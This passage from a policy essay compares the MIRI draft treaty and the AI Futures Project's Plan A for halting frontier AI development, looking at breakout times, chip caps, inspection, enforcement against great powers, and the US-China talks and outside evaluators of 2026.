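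| How soon the others find out | Days or weeks for a very large site, unclear for 1,000 chips (claim) | Quickly on declared chips (judgment), very uncertain for secret projects (claim) |
| What the others do | Sanctions, cyber operations, seizure (claim), which are hard to believe against a great power (judgment) | Shut down the cheater's declared chips (claim), at the risk of losing their own (judgment) |
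| Depth | Very deep, with a cap below models that already exist (claim) | Moderate until 2035, then very deep (judgment) |
| How long it must last | Possibly decades (claim), against 18.9 months in Gan's example (model) | Five years (claim), from a level that Gan's dates do not cover (judgment) |
| Result | Could hold between two frightened governments that also cap chip production (judgment) | Easier to join, but harder to keep once the 2035 pause begins (judgment) |

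The entries on duration, the cheater's gain and the others' response decide these results.

### Chip production and the length of the halt

In the simple version of Gan's catch-up example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. If computing power doubles every six months throughout a five-year halt, a follower that breaks out at the end needs less than one month, or about two and a half months if the doubling takes nine. Hardly any inspection system could detect such a fast breakout early enough to leave time to respond.

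These figures do not apply directly to either proposal, because both halts start at different levels of AI capability from Gan's. His halt begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Plan A's pause begins at the far end of his scale, where he assumes that the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast, so his 18.9 months are not directly comparable with Plan A's 60. But the later start gives no reason to expect a slower breakout. MIRI's halt was meant to begin below Gan's starting level, which should leave more time.

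Unlike Gan's example, the MIRI draft lets an Executive Council limit yearly chip production so that members cannot stockpile chips for a breakout. If both chips and algorithms stayed fixed, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, no matter how long the halt had lasted. But the limit is optional, and either the United States or China could block it because the Council acts by consensus. Making the limit compulsory from the first day would do more to help the treaty last than most of its other clauses.

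Scher and colleagues also discuss shutting down existing chips and the industry that makes them, which might give the other parties a decade or more to respond to a breakout. They decide against it because the chips have safe and valuable uses. Giving up that response time to keep those uses is reasonable only if the inspections work.

### What a cheater starts with

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. On their assumptions about efficiency, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A small secret project could therefore break the rules quickly without gaining much.

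That protection disappears if algorithms keep improving. After four years of improvement at the historical rate, the hidden chips could match that larger run's capability in about two weeks. The research ban is therefore as important as the chip controls, and it will be harder to check, since a researcher can work on an algorithm without a data centre. A government may find it easiest to hide violations at a declared site, because the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence facilities.

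Under Plan A, by contrast, both countries have expert-level AI when the pause begins, so a cheater could use those models for AI research without training a new one. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early, because inspectors can check that nobody is training a new model much more easily than they can check what existing models are being used for.

In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this will soon matter, if it does not already. A version of the MIRI treaty signed now would probably need to monitor how members use existing models, which the original restrictions largely avoid.

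Transparency has mixed effects on the cheater's gain. Publishing algorithms would give a lagging country more reason to join, and would make it harder for companies to develop dangerous methods unnoticed. It would also bring the two rivals closer to equality, which makes Gan's halt fail sooner or never begin. Any hold-out could read the published algorithms too, so it would lack only the chips.

### Whether anyone would carry out the response

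Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a state that pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, which counts as success in controlling nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their own standard even one such failure would be unacceptable.

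MIRI's enforcement ladder is believable against a small country that imports its chips. Against the United States or China, seizing hardware would mean attacking a nuclear power, so a state harmed by the violation would more likely resume training. MIRI similarly expects that states with their own chips might abandon the treaty and join the race if they were unsure they could stop a violator. The threat of such an exit could deter a cheater, but the proposal treats it as a way for the treaty to fail and sets no rules for using it.

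The draft lets the Council approve challenge inspections and remotely disable chips that have the right hardware. If the Council's consensus rule applies to those decisions, a founding member could veto action against itself. The other founder would still have its spies and its own right to retaliate, but it could do little through the treaty.

Plan A handles this better, because the injured state can shut down its rival's chips without anyone's permission and without racing or striking the rival's home territory. Carrying out the threat would still hurt the injured state, since the cheater can shut down its chips in return. Once the cheater offers to stop cheating, both states would rather keep their chips running, so renegotiation weakens this threat as it did the grim trigger.

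The messages also would not control a secret cluster, which the cheater would build to run without them. Mutual destruction therefore deters an open breakout on declared chips much better than a hidden one. Plan A's result depends heavily on its modelling of covert projects. *Additional research for plan a* describes that modelling as a best guess and reports that team members had different intuitions and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty".

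The deterrent also has to work despite the computing power that builds up while AI development is slow. Forethought accepts that a much faster race after a collapse adds little danger if an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone. But if the ordinary risk is 10 per cent because shortages of computing power would slow progress, the build-up could greatly increase the danger.

Suppose a deal has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing into a race that has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and is otherwise safe. Its total extinction risk is 15 per cent. A government that puts the risk of an ordinary race at 10 per cent should refuse the deal, while one that puts it at 99 per cent should accept, even if a collapse meant certain extinction. Governments that agree on every detail of Plan A could therefore still disagree about whether it is worth signing.

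### How the proposers answer the charge of defection

The MIRI team replies that building superintelligence outside the agreement would be "a visible, difficult, losing bet". The members would control the supply of advanced chips, so hold-outs could not replace their own chips when these wore out or became obsolete. Members would bar their citizens from helping forbidden projects abroad, and would pay for former AI researchers to move into safer work. Poorer countries would get technical assistance and access to the members' computing clusters.

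This is a strong answer for most third countries but a weaker one for the United States and China, because the plan relies on both to control the supply of chips and to punish everyone else. If either left, the plan would lose a large part of its enforcement system. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their draft therefore failed the first test, that each state must prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. They hope that better understanding of the risks will change this.

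According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the AI Futures Project's plan starts from the expectation that a permanent pause would collapse within a few years or decades, and that a secret project would be more likely to succeed the longer the pause lasted. For instance, a halt with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving five years but only a 21 per cent chance of surviving 30.

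Scher and colleagues concede that keeping their agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical", but argue that researchers might not solve the problem of controlling superintelligence in five years. If they didn't, a five-year halt would only have delayed the disaster. The disagreement is partly about how hard that research is, which no treaty design can settle.

A planned restart in 2040 need not create the last-round problem described earlier if joint supervision continues afterward, because each state would still have future cooperation to lose. But Plan A's own list of possible failures includes a leader who decides to scale up alone and dares the world to stop him, and regulators who defer too much to companies and approve systems whose risks they underestimate. Shutting down chips might deter the leader, but it would not deter the regulators, because they would believe they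 were following the rules.

### What diplomacy has supplied

No government has adopted either proposal, but officials and companies took some smaller steps in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

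The incident channel could help with false alarms. A government that saw a suspicious training run could ask about it before retaliating, though it would still need a way to check the answer. The dialogue could also help each government learn how much danger the other sees, which matters especially if they are in a coordination game and each fears stopping alone. The dialogue resembles the opening stage of the MIRI plan. But talks by themselves set no limit on training and give inspectors no access, so they do not help with the tests of retaliation, membership and depth.

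Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Their evaluations could provide practice in judging whether a company has reached a capability trigger. They would not yet give Beijing evidence it could trust, because the companies would choose the outside bodies that the evaluators work for and could still withhold sensitive findings, as Anthropic did with METR's.

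Coordination between American companies could reduce or increase the danger, depending on the method. Gan simulates several ways for a leading country to slow down while a foreign follower races. A monthly ceiling on risk cuts the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. This is because the ceiling slows the leader late, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Limiting capability research to 5 per cent of computing power from the start, with 25 per cent for safety, lowers the worldwide chance to 41 per cent.

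These results come from an illustrative model, but they are relevant to the order of Amodei's steps. In the simulation, American companies could adopt an early, steady limit without waiting for China and still keep their lead. A limit that tightened only near the most dangerous capabilities would need Chinese restraint at the same time, which neither the evaluators nor the new dialogue can secure yet.
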